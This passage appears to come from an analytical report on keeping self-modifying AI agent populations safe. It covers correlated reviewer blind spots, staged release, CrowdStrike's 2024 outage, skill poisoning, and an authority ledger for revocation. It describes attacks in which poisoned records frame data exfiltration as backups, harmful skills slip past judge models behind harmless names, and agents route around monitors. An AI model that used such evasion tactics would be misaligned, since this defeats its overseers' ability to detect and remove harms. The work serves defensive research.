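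These counts slightly overstate the problem, because a single test can cover many combinations. If testers switch on a random half of the 70 rules in each run, about 105 runs give a 95% chance that every triple has been active together at least once. But a test reveals a harmful triple only if its task also brings out the harm. The two skills from the invented company would pass any number of tests in which nobody had forged the mirror's identity, so testers would have to repeat those 105 runs for each kind of situation they could think of.

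The number of possibilities grows even faster with several agents. *Pandora's Toolbox* shows that watching a system of n agents for Nⁿ steps is enough to determine whether it ever requests a dangerous program, where N depends on the limits of a single agent. If N were 1,000, this could mean watching three agents for a billion steps, or ten agents for 10³⁰.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore moved most of the checking to the time when the agent acts. Their system keeps a record of which memories, instructions and tools might interact dangerously, and a language model helps decide which new combinations to add. When a task uses every part of a recorded combination, a monitor checks the resulting action before it takes effect. With this system, failures occurred in at most 1.27% of cases on the three benchmarks, and 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions required checks. The monitor can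 miss a combination that isn't in the record. It also covers only the components of one agent, so it would not detect a problem caused by 1,000 agents each retrying a request at the same time.

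## Can the agents check one another?

The company's agents make 20,000 revisions a day, far more than a few people could read, so an obvious solution is to have the agents review one another's changes. The reviewing agents must then reach the same decision even if some of them are faulty, and the decision must be right. In the early 1980s, computer scientists worked out how to reach agreement despite faults, but their methods don't check whether the agreed decision is right.

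### Agreement despite faulty agents

Suppose agent A reviews a change and tells the others whether to keep or reject it. All the sound agents should do the same thing, and if A is sound, they should follow its verdict. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that guaranteeing this despite f Byzantine faults takes at least 3f + 1 participants if recipients cannot prove to others what a sender told them.

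Three agents therefore cannot tolerate even one fault. Suppose B hears "keep" from A, while C reports that A said "reject". Either A or C could be faulty:

| Faulty agent | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B that A said |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Keep | Keep | Reject |
| A | Keep | Reject | Reject |

If C is faulty, B must keep the change, because A is sound. B cannot tell the two cases apart, so it must also keep the change if A is faulty. But in that case C has heard "reject" from A and "keep" from B. As far as C can tell, B might be the faulty one, so C must reject the change. The two sound agents then make different decisions. More messages would not help, because the faulty agent can stay consistent with what it has already said. The same argument, with three groups of f agents in place of A, B and C, shows that 3f agents cannot guarantee agreement when f of them are faulty.

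Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem when only one agent is faulty. A sends its verdict to B, C and D, and each of them passes on what it heard to the other two. Each then follows the majority of the three reports it has. If A is faulty, B, C and D are all sound and end up with the same three reports, so they make the same decision. If D is faulty, B still has "keep" from both A and C, which outweighs whatever D reports.

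By the same formula, 1,000 agents can tolerate 333 Byzantine faults. Digital signatures remove this limit because B can then show C exactly what A sent. If A signs two contradictory verdicts, the others can detect it, and the sound agents can agree no matter how many others are faulty. This works only if no agent can use another's signing key.

### What agreement leaves open

These methods ensure that sound agents make the same decision, but they don't ensure that the decision is good. An agent can follow the procedure and still approve an instruction that turns off certificate checking. If all 1,000 agents have the same gap in their specification, they may approve the instruction unanimously without any Byzantine faults.

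The limit on f is also an assumption, which operators usually justify by assuming that faults are independent. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of being faulty. A committee of four can tolerate one faulty agent and will have more than one about 5.2% of the time. A committee of ten can tolerate three and will have more than three about 1.3% of the time. But if there is also a 1% chance that a shared skill makes every member faulty at once, the failure rate will be at least 1% however large the committee is.

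Self-modifying agents are especially likely to become faulty together and exceed the limit. In the earlier outbreak that nobody cleaned up, if the change had affected how agents report their verdicts, the number of faulty agents would have passed the limit of 333 during the fifth day. An agent that retrains the shared model could make all 1,000 agents faulty at once.

### Diversity and its classic test

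Engineers try to prevent shared faults through diversity. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and the system takes the majority answer. If the teams make mistakes independently, their programs should rarely fail on the same input.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and in two of those cases eight versions failed at once.

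The programmers had worked separately, but many of them found the same parts of the problem hard. Diversity can still reduce failures, but by less than multiplying the separate failure rates would suggest. A shared specification can also make the versions fail together, because if it leaves out a harm, so does every version.

### Five reviewers with a shared blind spot

The same problem affects a committee of reviewers. Suppose five reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes, and the gate accepts a change if at least three approve it. If their misses are independent, the share of bad changes that pass is

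10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. All of them then miss the same 5% of bad changes. On the other 95%, each reviewer misses 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, independently, so a majority misses about 0.13% of those. The total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 5.1%.

Each reviewer is exactly as good as before, but nearly six times as many bad changes pass. The table compares other ways to use the reviewers:

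| Decision rule | Bad changes missed, independent errors | Bad changes missed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Majority of 15 | 0.003% | 5.0% |
| Any of the five can veto | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| Majority of five, plus a veto for an outsider | 0.09% | 0.5% |

Adding ten more reviewers with the same blind spot makes almost no difference, but adding one outsider who doesn't have it reduces the misses by 90%, even though the outsider misses 10% of bad changes. The outsider needs a veto, because its objection would lose five to one in an ordinary vote.

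Vetoes also block good changes. If each of the five reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of good changes, independently of the others, a majority vote rejects only 0.9% of them. Giving all five a veto raises the share rejected to 41%. It is therefore better to give a veto to one reviewer with different blind spots than to every reviewer with similar ones.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

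For the company, the arithmetic depends on how often different models fail at the same time. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. When two models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

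Mixing model families seems to help a little. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, after adjusting for other differences. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in another 2025 study. A company that replaces its reviewers with the best model from each developer may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

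Shared mistakes also distort reviews. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the first model accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. A model like this reviewing other agents' changes could approve mistakes it would make itself and reject real improvements.

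These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they cannot replace the 5% blind spot in the example. Reviewers who wrongly approve a change always give the same answer, so a gate's reliability depends on how often they are wrong about the same change. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring this. All 37 models in its comparison missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Even if every model had missed 80% of the questions, independent errors would have produced only about three such cases. The answer key may have been wrong for a few of the 160, and the models are now old.

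Models' errors were still strongly correlated in a more recent test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Weaker models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy, but if the models' errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 would be right about 98% of the time even if each model were right only 75% of the time.

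On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the correct answer was often available even when the majority missed it. A gate could therefore let a single objection trigger an investigation instead of letting the majority override it. However, none of these studies tested reviewers of self-modifications, and a model may be better or worse at finding harmful code than at answering exam questions.

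If mixing model families reduced the shared blind spot from 5% to 3% of bad changes, while each reviewer still missed 10% overall, a majority of five would miss about 3.3%. That would be an improvement, but still nearly four times the rate for independent reviewers. Mixing base models also generally prevents the subliminal transfer of traits through training data.

### The argument that closed societies lose their safety

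Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, go further and argue that no society of agents can continually improve itself, stay completely isolated and remain safe all at once. If they are right, no arrangement of reviewers inside such a society could keep it safe indefinitely.

Their argument treats safety as a distance between two probability distributions. One, π\*, gives the outputs an ideally safe system would produce. The other, Pₜ, gives what the agents actually produce in round t. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

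D(π\*‖Pₜ) = Σ π\*(z) log[π\*(z)/Pₜ(z)],

where the sum covers every possible output z. If the ideal is to refuse 99% of some type of request, a system that refuses 90% has a divergence of about 0.07, and one that refuses 70% has a divergence of about 0.31.

In each round, the agents generate N texts, perhaps filter them by their own criteria, and retrain on what remains. Isolation means that the agents' next state, Θₜ₊₁, depends on their current state, Θₜ, but receives no new information about π\*. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then gives

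I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ),

where I measures how much the agents' state reveals about the ideal. Information lost in one round cannot come back later without outside help.

Wang and colleagues explain how the loss might happen. If a safe behaviour makes up a share p of the agents' outputs, a round of N training texts contains no example of it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN). For example, if agents politely refuse a rare type of request in one output in 10,000, and each round uses 10,000 texts, about 37% of rounds contain no such refusal. They assume that a behaviour becomes less likely when the training texts contain neither it nor anything similar, so rare safe behaviours tend to fade. The agents then either produce more unsafe outputs or repeat a narrow range of safe ones.

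This is a plausible route to decline, but it doesn't prove that decline is inevitable. The inequality allows the information to stay constant, and it concerns how much information the agents' state contains about the ideal, not how safely the agents behave. The argument also requires uncertainty about π\*. If π\* is a single fixed distribution, as in the paper's definition, the mutual information is zero from the start and cannot fall. The step from fading behaviours to greater divergence applies only once some safe behaviours have already become rare. It also relies partly on an increase in a lower bound on the divergence, which does not show that the divergence itself increases.

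There are also simple counterexamples to the broader claim that isolation alone makes the loss of safety inevitable. A society of agents could use the certificate tool with a proved contract, which none of them can edit. The tool would keep rejecting forged servers without any new information from outside. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest comparing the agents with their original model and restoring it if they drift too far. Storing the original model requires no outside information either, so if this works, it is a second counterexample. They could reply that restoring the model interrupts continual improvement, but then their conclusion depends on a very strict definition of improvement.

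### Evidence of decline in closed systems

Wang and colleagues support their argument with examples from Moltbook, the social network for agents. They interpret the spread of Crustafarianism as a shared hallucination, and one agent's repeated posting of the same irrelevant compliment as a sign of collapse. These are weak tests of the theory. People can instruct the agents on Moltbook, so the network isn't isolated, and the examples do not show that the agents' models changed. A simple promotional script could have posted the compliment.

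In more relevant experiments, Wang and colleagues ran two systems based on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. One changed its weights through reinforcement learning, while agents in the other discussed topics and saved summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers attacked the models with 50 harmful requests and tested their truthfulness on 817 questions. With reinforcement learning, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the memory system, resistance to attacks declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster. These results show that decline can happen, but they come from 20 rounds with one small model that was already easy to attack, given its initial harmfulness score of 3.6.

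Other results suggest that decline is common. In tests designed to provoke failures, *SEABench* (2026) counted 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%) by agents that modified themselves, and 833 in the same number of attempts (24%) by unmodified agents. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) found that refusal rates in three model families fell by about 25 percentage points over 500 steps of self-training, then levelled off at 70% to 75%. This is a serious loss, but it does not suggest that safety always disappears.

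*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a self-modifying system can preserve a safety property without human input. The current evidence supports that conclusion better than the conclusion that it is impossible.

### How much outside supervision helps

Roesner and Kohno cited an earlier version of Shi and colleagues' study of outside supervision. In the current version, *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor is a language model outside the training loop, so the results are only indirect evidence about human reviewers.

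Shi and colleagues used two systems, AZR and R-Zero, in which models set themselves problems and train on their attempts to solve them. The supervisor reads the problem, plan, reasoning and answer, along with statistics on how many answers were correct. It points out errors and risks but doesn't provide solutions. The system then adds a summary of these comments to the model's instructions for the next step.

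The table shows two measures of safety, both in per cent. Attack success is the average failure rate on three tests with harmful requests, so lower is better. Resistance is the share of cases in which past rewards in a model's memory did not mislead it, so higher is better.

| Self-trained model | Attack success: original | Unsupervised | Supervised | Resistance: original | Unsupervised | Supervised |
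|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR-Coder-3B | 15.6 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| AZR-7B | 20.9 | 19.7 | 19.1 | 56.1 | 36.6 | 46.3 |
| AZR-Coder-7B | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 58.5 | 53.7 | 61.0 |
| AZR-Coder-14B | 13.7 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 73.2 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| R-Zero-4B | 20.1 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 56.1 | 29.3 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero-8B | 19.2 | 12.8 | 7.9 | 61.0 | 34.1 | 73.2 |

Attacks succeeded less often against supervised models than unsupervised ones in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 6.0 points. Self-training reduced resistance in five models, and supervision restored at least part of the loss in each. A fixed safety prompt explains some but not all of the benefit. For R-Zero-8B, the prompt raised resistance only from 34.1% to 43.9%.

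The results also show that closed systems do not always become less safe in every respect. Both R-Zero models became harder to attack as they trained without supervision, although their resistance to misleading rewards fell sharply. An operator who measured only attack success would have thought that self-training had made them safer.

The gains in resistance call for some caution because the test seems to have about 41 cases, given that all the percentages are multiples of 1/41, and AZR-Coder-14B improved by two cases. The supervisor's instructions also describe the behaviour that the test measures, including unnecessary freebies given to satisfy past preferences, so the results may not extend to harms that nobody has described to the supervisor.

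Shi and colleagues also varied how often the supervisor reviewed each stage of the work. Reviewing 30% to 40% of the time produced most of the average gain across coding, mathematics and safety. More capable supervisors helped only modestly. Removing feedback on the final results lowered performance the most, by an average of 14.3%. These results suggest that an operator need not review everything, but they come from training runs of at most 400 steps. The default supervisor was also a Qwen model reviewing other Qwen models, so it may have missed some of the same errors they did.

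People could provide a more independent check, but their time is limited. If each review took five minutes, reading all 20,000 daily revisions would require more than 200 full-time reviewers. *Agentic Evolution* argues that reliable improvement still depends on human judgement in many areas, and that relying on AI can weaken people's ability to judge independently. This effect depends on the task and how people use the AI.

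The company could let model reviewers decide which changes people read. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 daily changes are bad and the five reviewers share the 5% blind spot. Each reviewer also objects to 2% of good changes, independently of the others. If people read every change that at least one reviewer objects to, they have about 2,000 to read each day, which is enough work for about 21 people. They still don't see the five bad changes that all the reviewers approve.

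Reading a random 1% of the unanimously approved changes would add about 180 reviews a day. If people recognise a bad change when they read it, they would find one of the hidden bad changes about every 20 days. Even one find would let the company add the missing rule to the specification and search the accepted changes for similar bad ones.

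## Can a bad modification be stopped during release or removed afterwards?

The company's random checks take about 20 days to find one of the hidden bad changes, and by then roughly 100 others have gone into use. The company therefore also needs ways to limit what an approved change can do and to remove it if it turns out bad.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the operator gives a change to a few agents, watches them, and then gives it to more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a change causes a visible harm once per 1,000 agent-hours on average, and ten agents try it for a day. They complete 240 agent-hours, so the expected number of harms is 0.24, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.24), or about 79%. If the operator then gives the change to 10,000 agents, they will cause an average of ten harms an hour. The operator would need to watch the ten agents for about 3,000 agent-hours,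 or 12.5 days, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm.

Adding stages works better than extending the first one. If 10, then 100, then 1,000 agents try the change for a day each, the change has about a 7% chance of passing the first two stages unnoticed and almost no chance of passing the third. These figures assume that the operator notices every harm. If the operator notices only one in 20, the change passes all three stages about 26% of the time, after causing about 25 unnoticed harms.

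A harm that looks like an ordinary failure is even harder to notice. Suppose agents normally fail 5% of their jobs and the change raises this to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the operator has to compare about 8,200 jobs done with the change to as many done without it. Ten agents doing 20 jobs a day each would need 41 days to complete 8,200 jobs.

The invented company cannot do this for every revision. Its 1,000 agents make 20,000 revisions, but if each trial takes ten agents a full day, they can run only 100 trials a day. Staged release is more practical for changes that many agents will use, such as new library skills or a retrained model.

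These figures also assume that the risk is the same in every hour, so that running 240 agents for an hour reveals as much as running ten for a day. If a harm takes a month to appear, no number of agents will reveal it in a day. The certificate instruction may do no visible damage until somebody impersonates a server. The company could catch it sooner by logging every connection an agent makes without checking a certificate, but someone has to know in advance that such connections are worth logging. If one job in 500 involves an untrusted certificate, ten agents have a 95% chance of encountering one within about 7.5 days.

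Some harms appear only at scale. At least 167 agents must follow the retry rule to overload the database, so only the 1,000-agent stage could reveal the problem, and only if the database failed during the trial. That is a good reason to cause such a failure deliberately in a test environment.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update for its Falcon sensor, a program that monitors computers for attacks, and Windows machines that received it began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

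The update contained detection rules, which the sensor reads as data, much as an agent reads an instruction file. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault began in February, when a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Testing missed the mismatch partly because the test rules had a wildcard in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The first rules sent to customers had the same wildcard and caused no trouble. In July, a new rule required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, reached invalid memory and crashed the machine.

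CrowdStrike checked the new rules with a program called the Content Validator, which approved them because it was written on the mistaken assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The company had stress-tested this type of rule with one example, but it did not run every later rule in the sensor before release. The success of earlier releases was no evidence that the new rules were safe, because none of those releases had used the last field.

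CrowdStrike concluded that each new rule should go out in stages. A rule now goes first to a small trial and then to successively larger groups, with time to collect data before each expansion. Customers can also choose when and where to accept updates. CrowdStrike also added a check to the sensor that prevents it from reading past the end of the list, so a similar mistake in a rule should no longer crash the machine.

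A staged release would very probably have caught this fault, because machines crashed as soon as the sensor next applied the rule. The case is strong evidence against releasing a change everywhere at once, but it does not show that staging catches rare or delayed harms.

Recovery was slow. Administrators had to apply the workaround by hand on each computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

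### Isolation and its cost

A staged trial works only if the change stays with the agents that are trying it. If those agents can publish skills or message other agents, the change may spread before the operator decides whether to release it.

Isolation can prevent this, and it also limits faults that nobody has noticed. The company could put agents on separate networks and make the shared library read-only, so agents can load skills but only the release procedure can add them. It could also stop agents from editing the instruction file that the harness loads at every start. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, texts spread much better from that file than from other files, which suggests that this restriction would help.

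However, isolation fails if the operator overlooks a connection. OpenAI's agents, for example, communicated through the service from which they installed software. Separate networks also don't protect against a fault in a model that all the agents share.

Isolation also blocks useful changes. Suppose the company divides its 1,000 agents into 20 groups of 50 that share nothing. A skill that spreads by copying can then reach at most 50 agents, whereas an outbreak with R = 1.5 could reach about 580 in the undivided population. But if each agent has a one in 1,000 chance per day of discovering a particular useful skill, the undivided population finds it in about a day. The isolated groups need about 20 days on average, and each must find it separately.

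*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) provides some evidence of this drawback. Its groups of agents, which share their records, fixed bugs in their harness in 1.4 rounds on average. Earlier methods, in which separate branches did not share experience, took five. The methods may differ in other ways, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

As a compromise, the groups could exchange skills once a week through the release procedure. Useful skills would then reach the other groups within days of their discovery. Bad skills could spread the same way, but only after passing a staged trial.

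### Why restoring an old version may not be enough

If a fault exists only in one agent's instruction file, the company can restore an earlier copy. It has to know when the fault appeared, and it loses any improvements made since then. Restoring an agent to its state of ten days ago discards about 200 revisions. If the certificate skill is still in the library, the restored agent may copy it again, so the company should withdraw the skill first.

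A fault is harder to remove once agents have turned it into something new. Some agents convert records of past jobs into reusable skills and store the two separately. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleting a harmful record also stops the skills derived from it. In their set-up, an attacker can add a record to the agent's history, for instance through a shared pool of past jobs, but cannot edit the skill library or the code that writes skills. The record presents a harmful action as routine work, for example by describing a transfer of data to an outsider as a backup.

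They gave 65 of these records to two skill-writing systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, and tested SkillX on 25 tasks chosen to trigger the harmful skills. Ten tasks triggered a harmful skill before they deleted the source records and eight did afterwards, so they report that 80% of the attacks persisted. The deletion did not alter the skill library, so the small drop may reflect chance differences in which skills the model chose. When the agent had the original records in its context instead, they triggered harm in 17 tasks, so the attack worked less often through skills but was harder to remove.

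Turning records into skills also made the harm harder to recognise. A judge model flagged 98.5% of the records but 11.4% of the skills that SkillX derived from them. For Anything2Skill's main mode, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%. Harmless-sounding names and descriptions seem to be part of the reason. In samples of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only their content, but 10% when it also saw their names and descriptions. People searching for leftover copies should probably read a skill's content before its description.

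These results come from one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which also served as the judge. Ying and colleagues counted a skill as triggered if the agent selected it and either the judge or a list of suspicious patterns flagged it, so the counts don't measure actual harm. They could also be too low, because the judge missed most of the harmful skills. In a separate test, harmful skills were triggered in 56.2% of attack tasks. However, 305 of the 356 skills in that library came from poisoned records, probably a far larger share than in most real libraries.

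Removing some bad skills may also lead agents to use others. Ying and colleagues tested a monitor that blocked a list of dangerous actions, and it stopped every attack in 15 tasks. When they also removed suspicious skills beforehand, two attacks succeeded. They think the agents switched to skills whose actions were not on the monitor's list. However, a difference of two in 15 could easily be due to chance.

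### Finding every copy

*EVOMAL* (2026) studied coding agents that copy a malicious skill into their own skills. After the researchers withdrew the original, the copies written by one model kept spreading, while the task-specific copies written by two other models dropped out of use. The spread could continue only if agents copied the malicious part into new skills and other agents could later find those skills.

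Shang and colleagues argue formally that if at least one descendant of a bad skill has inherited its flaw, removing only the original recovers less performance than removing the whole family. They conclude that the damage is irreversible and that the gate must stop bad skills before agents use them. That conclusion seems too strong, because an operator with complete records could remove the whole family.

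The records are likely to have gaps. Suppose each bad skill leads to two derived skills in the next generation, giving 62 descendants after five generations. If the company's records include 90% of the links between a skill and those derived from it, the chance of tracing a skill in generation k back to the original is 0.9ᵏ. The company would expect to find about 40 of the 62, because a missing link hides both the derived skill and all of its descendants. If the remaining 22 have an R above 1, the outbreak can start again.

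The company could be more cautious and treat every agent that loaded the skill as suspect. But if 100 agents loaded it and the company discovers the problem three days later, those agents will have made 6,000 revisions. Reversing all of them would discard many good changes, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 500 hours.

Pu and colleagues recommend recording each item's sources, parents, permissions and dependencies, so that operators can quarantine known descendants and then test whether the bad influence remains. Cleanup also has to cover cached copies, access credentials and agents' unfinished actions. The tests must target the fault itself, because further improvement on clean benchmarks did not remove the certificate fault. Pu and colleagues propose experiments that compare removing only the source with removing its descendants too. These experiments would measure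 both later harm and the return of normal service.

Even a perfect cleanup of the agents would not undo what they had already done elsewhere. If an agent had turned off certificate checking in customers' software, the company would still have to find the affected customers and send them a correction. If an agent had leaked private data, the company could replace stolen passwords but could not make the rest of the data private again. It may therefore be worth delaying irreversible actions so that someone can still cancel them, even though this slows the agents down.

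### The authority ledger

When the company cannot find every descendant of a bad agent, it may still be able to stop them from acting. Zhu and Wang designed their external ledger partly for this purpose, since an agent needs its approval for every protected action, such as making a payment. Each version of an agent has its own entry, with a new serial number, a list of its ancestors and a limited allowance. The example below follows an allowance of 100 units:

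| Step | Total spent | Remaining allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A spends 25 units | 25 | A: 75 |
| B and C replace A | 25 | B: 40, C: 35 |
| B spends 10 units | 35 | B: 30, C: 35 |
| The company restores A's old code in place of B, as agent D | 35 | D: 30, C: 35 |

The amount spent plus the remaining allowances never exceeds the original 100. D runs the same code as A, but the ledger lists it as a new agent that needs fresh approval. D receives only what B had left, so the company cannot accidentally renew a spent budget by restoring old code.

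To revoke an agent's authority, the company adds its mark to a permanent list. The ledger then refuses every new protected action by an agent that has this mark among its ancestors:

permitted only if (agent's own and ancestors' marks) ∩ (revoked marks) = ∅.

The company does not have to find the descendants first. An agent that has been offline for a month will have its next request refused, even if it still has an old permission.

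Revocation can also stop useful agents. In the example, revoking B would stop D, because the ledger records D as B's successor even though D runs A's code. The company could give a clean version a completely new allowance, but the protocol permits this only when no other agent in that population is active. The company would therefore have to stop C first.

The ledger tracks transfers of authority but not the copying of text, which is a more serious limitation for the invented company. If C had copied the certificate instruction from B, revoking B would not affect C. Most of the 1,000 agents would acquire the instruction by copying it, so the company would still need records of which skills each agent had loaded.

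### What the proof and tests cover

Besides the limits on total authority, Zhu and Wang prove that no new protected action can rely on revoked authority, that an old agent and its replacement can never both use the same allowance, and that an agent cannot approve itself.

These results depend on ten assumptions. The most demanding are that every protected action goes through the ledger's checks, that nobody can forge or rewrite the records, and that the ledger has every agent's complete ancestry. Each action's description must also include everything relevant to the decision. The proof does not cover payments an agent makes through an unmonitored account. Each approval must come from someone independent of the agent, but the prototype relies on a fixed list of who controls whom, so it could miss a hidden connection.

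In a small evaluation, the prototype decided all 32 cases as intended, 14 of them legitimate requests and 18 violations. A simpler rule that checks each successor separately against its parent's limit got 29 right. Another, which cancels an agent's authority after any change, refused all 18 violations but also all 14 legitimate requests. Zhu and Wang also interrupted one replacement at 16 points. Each time, the system recovered with either the old agent or the new one active, but not both.

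The researchers wrote the cases and expected answers themselves, so the results show that the prototype follows its design but don't measure how often it would prevent harm in practice. For the Darwin Gödel Machine test, they chose a single edit in advance and did not run the system's full self-modification cycle.

The ledger also cannot determine whether a change is good. An agent with permission to write software for customers can write insecure software without exceeding any limit. However, the ledger can reduce the harm from a mistaken approval. For example, the company could replace an agent with two successors, one with the old instructions and 95 units and one with the new instructions and five. If the new instructions are bad, the agent that has them can spend at most five units during the trial. Zhu and Wang's theory allows this if the original agent has enough slots for both successors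 to act at once. The prototype does not, because it never gives two active agents the same permission.
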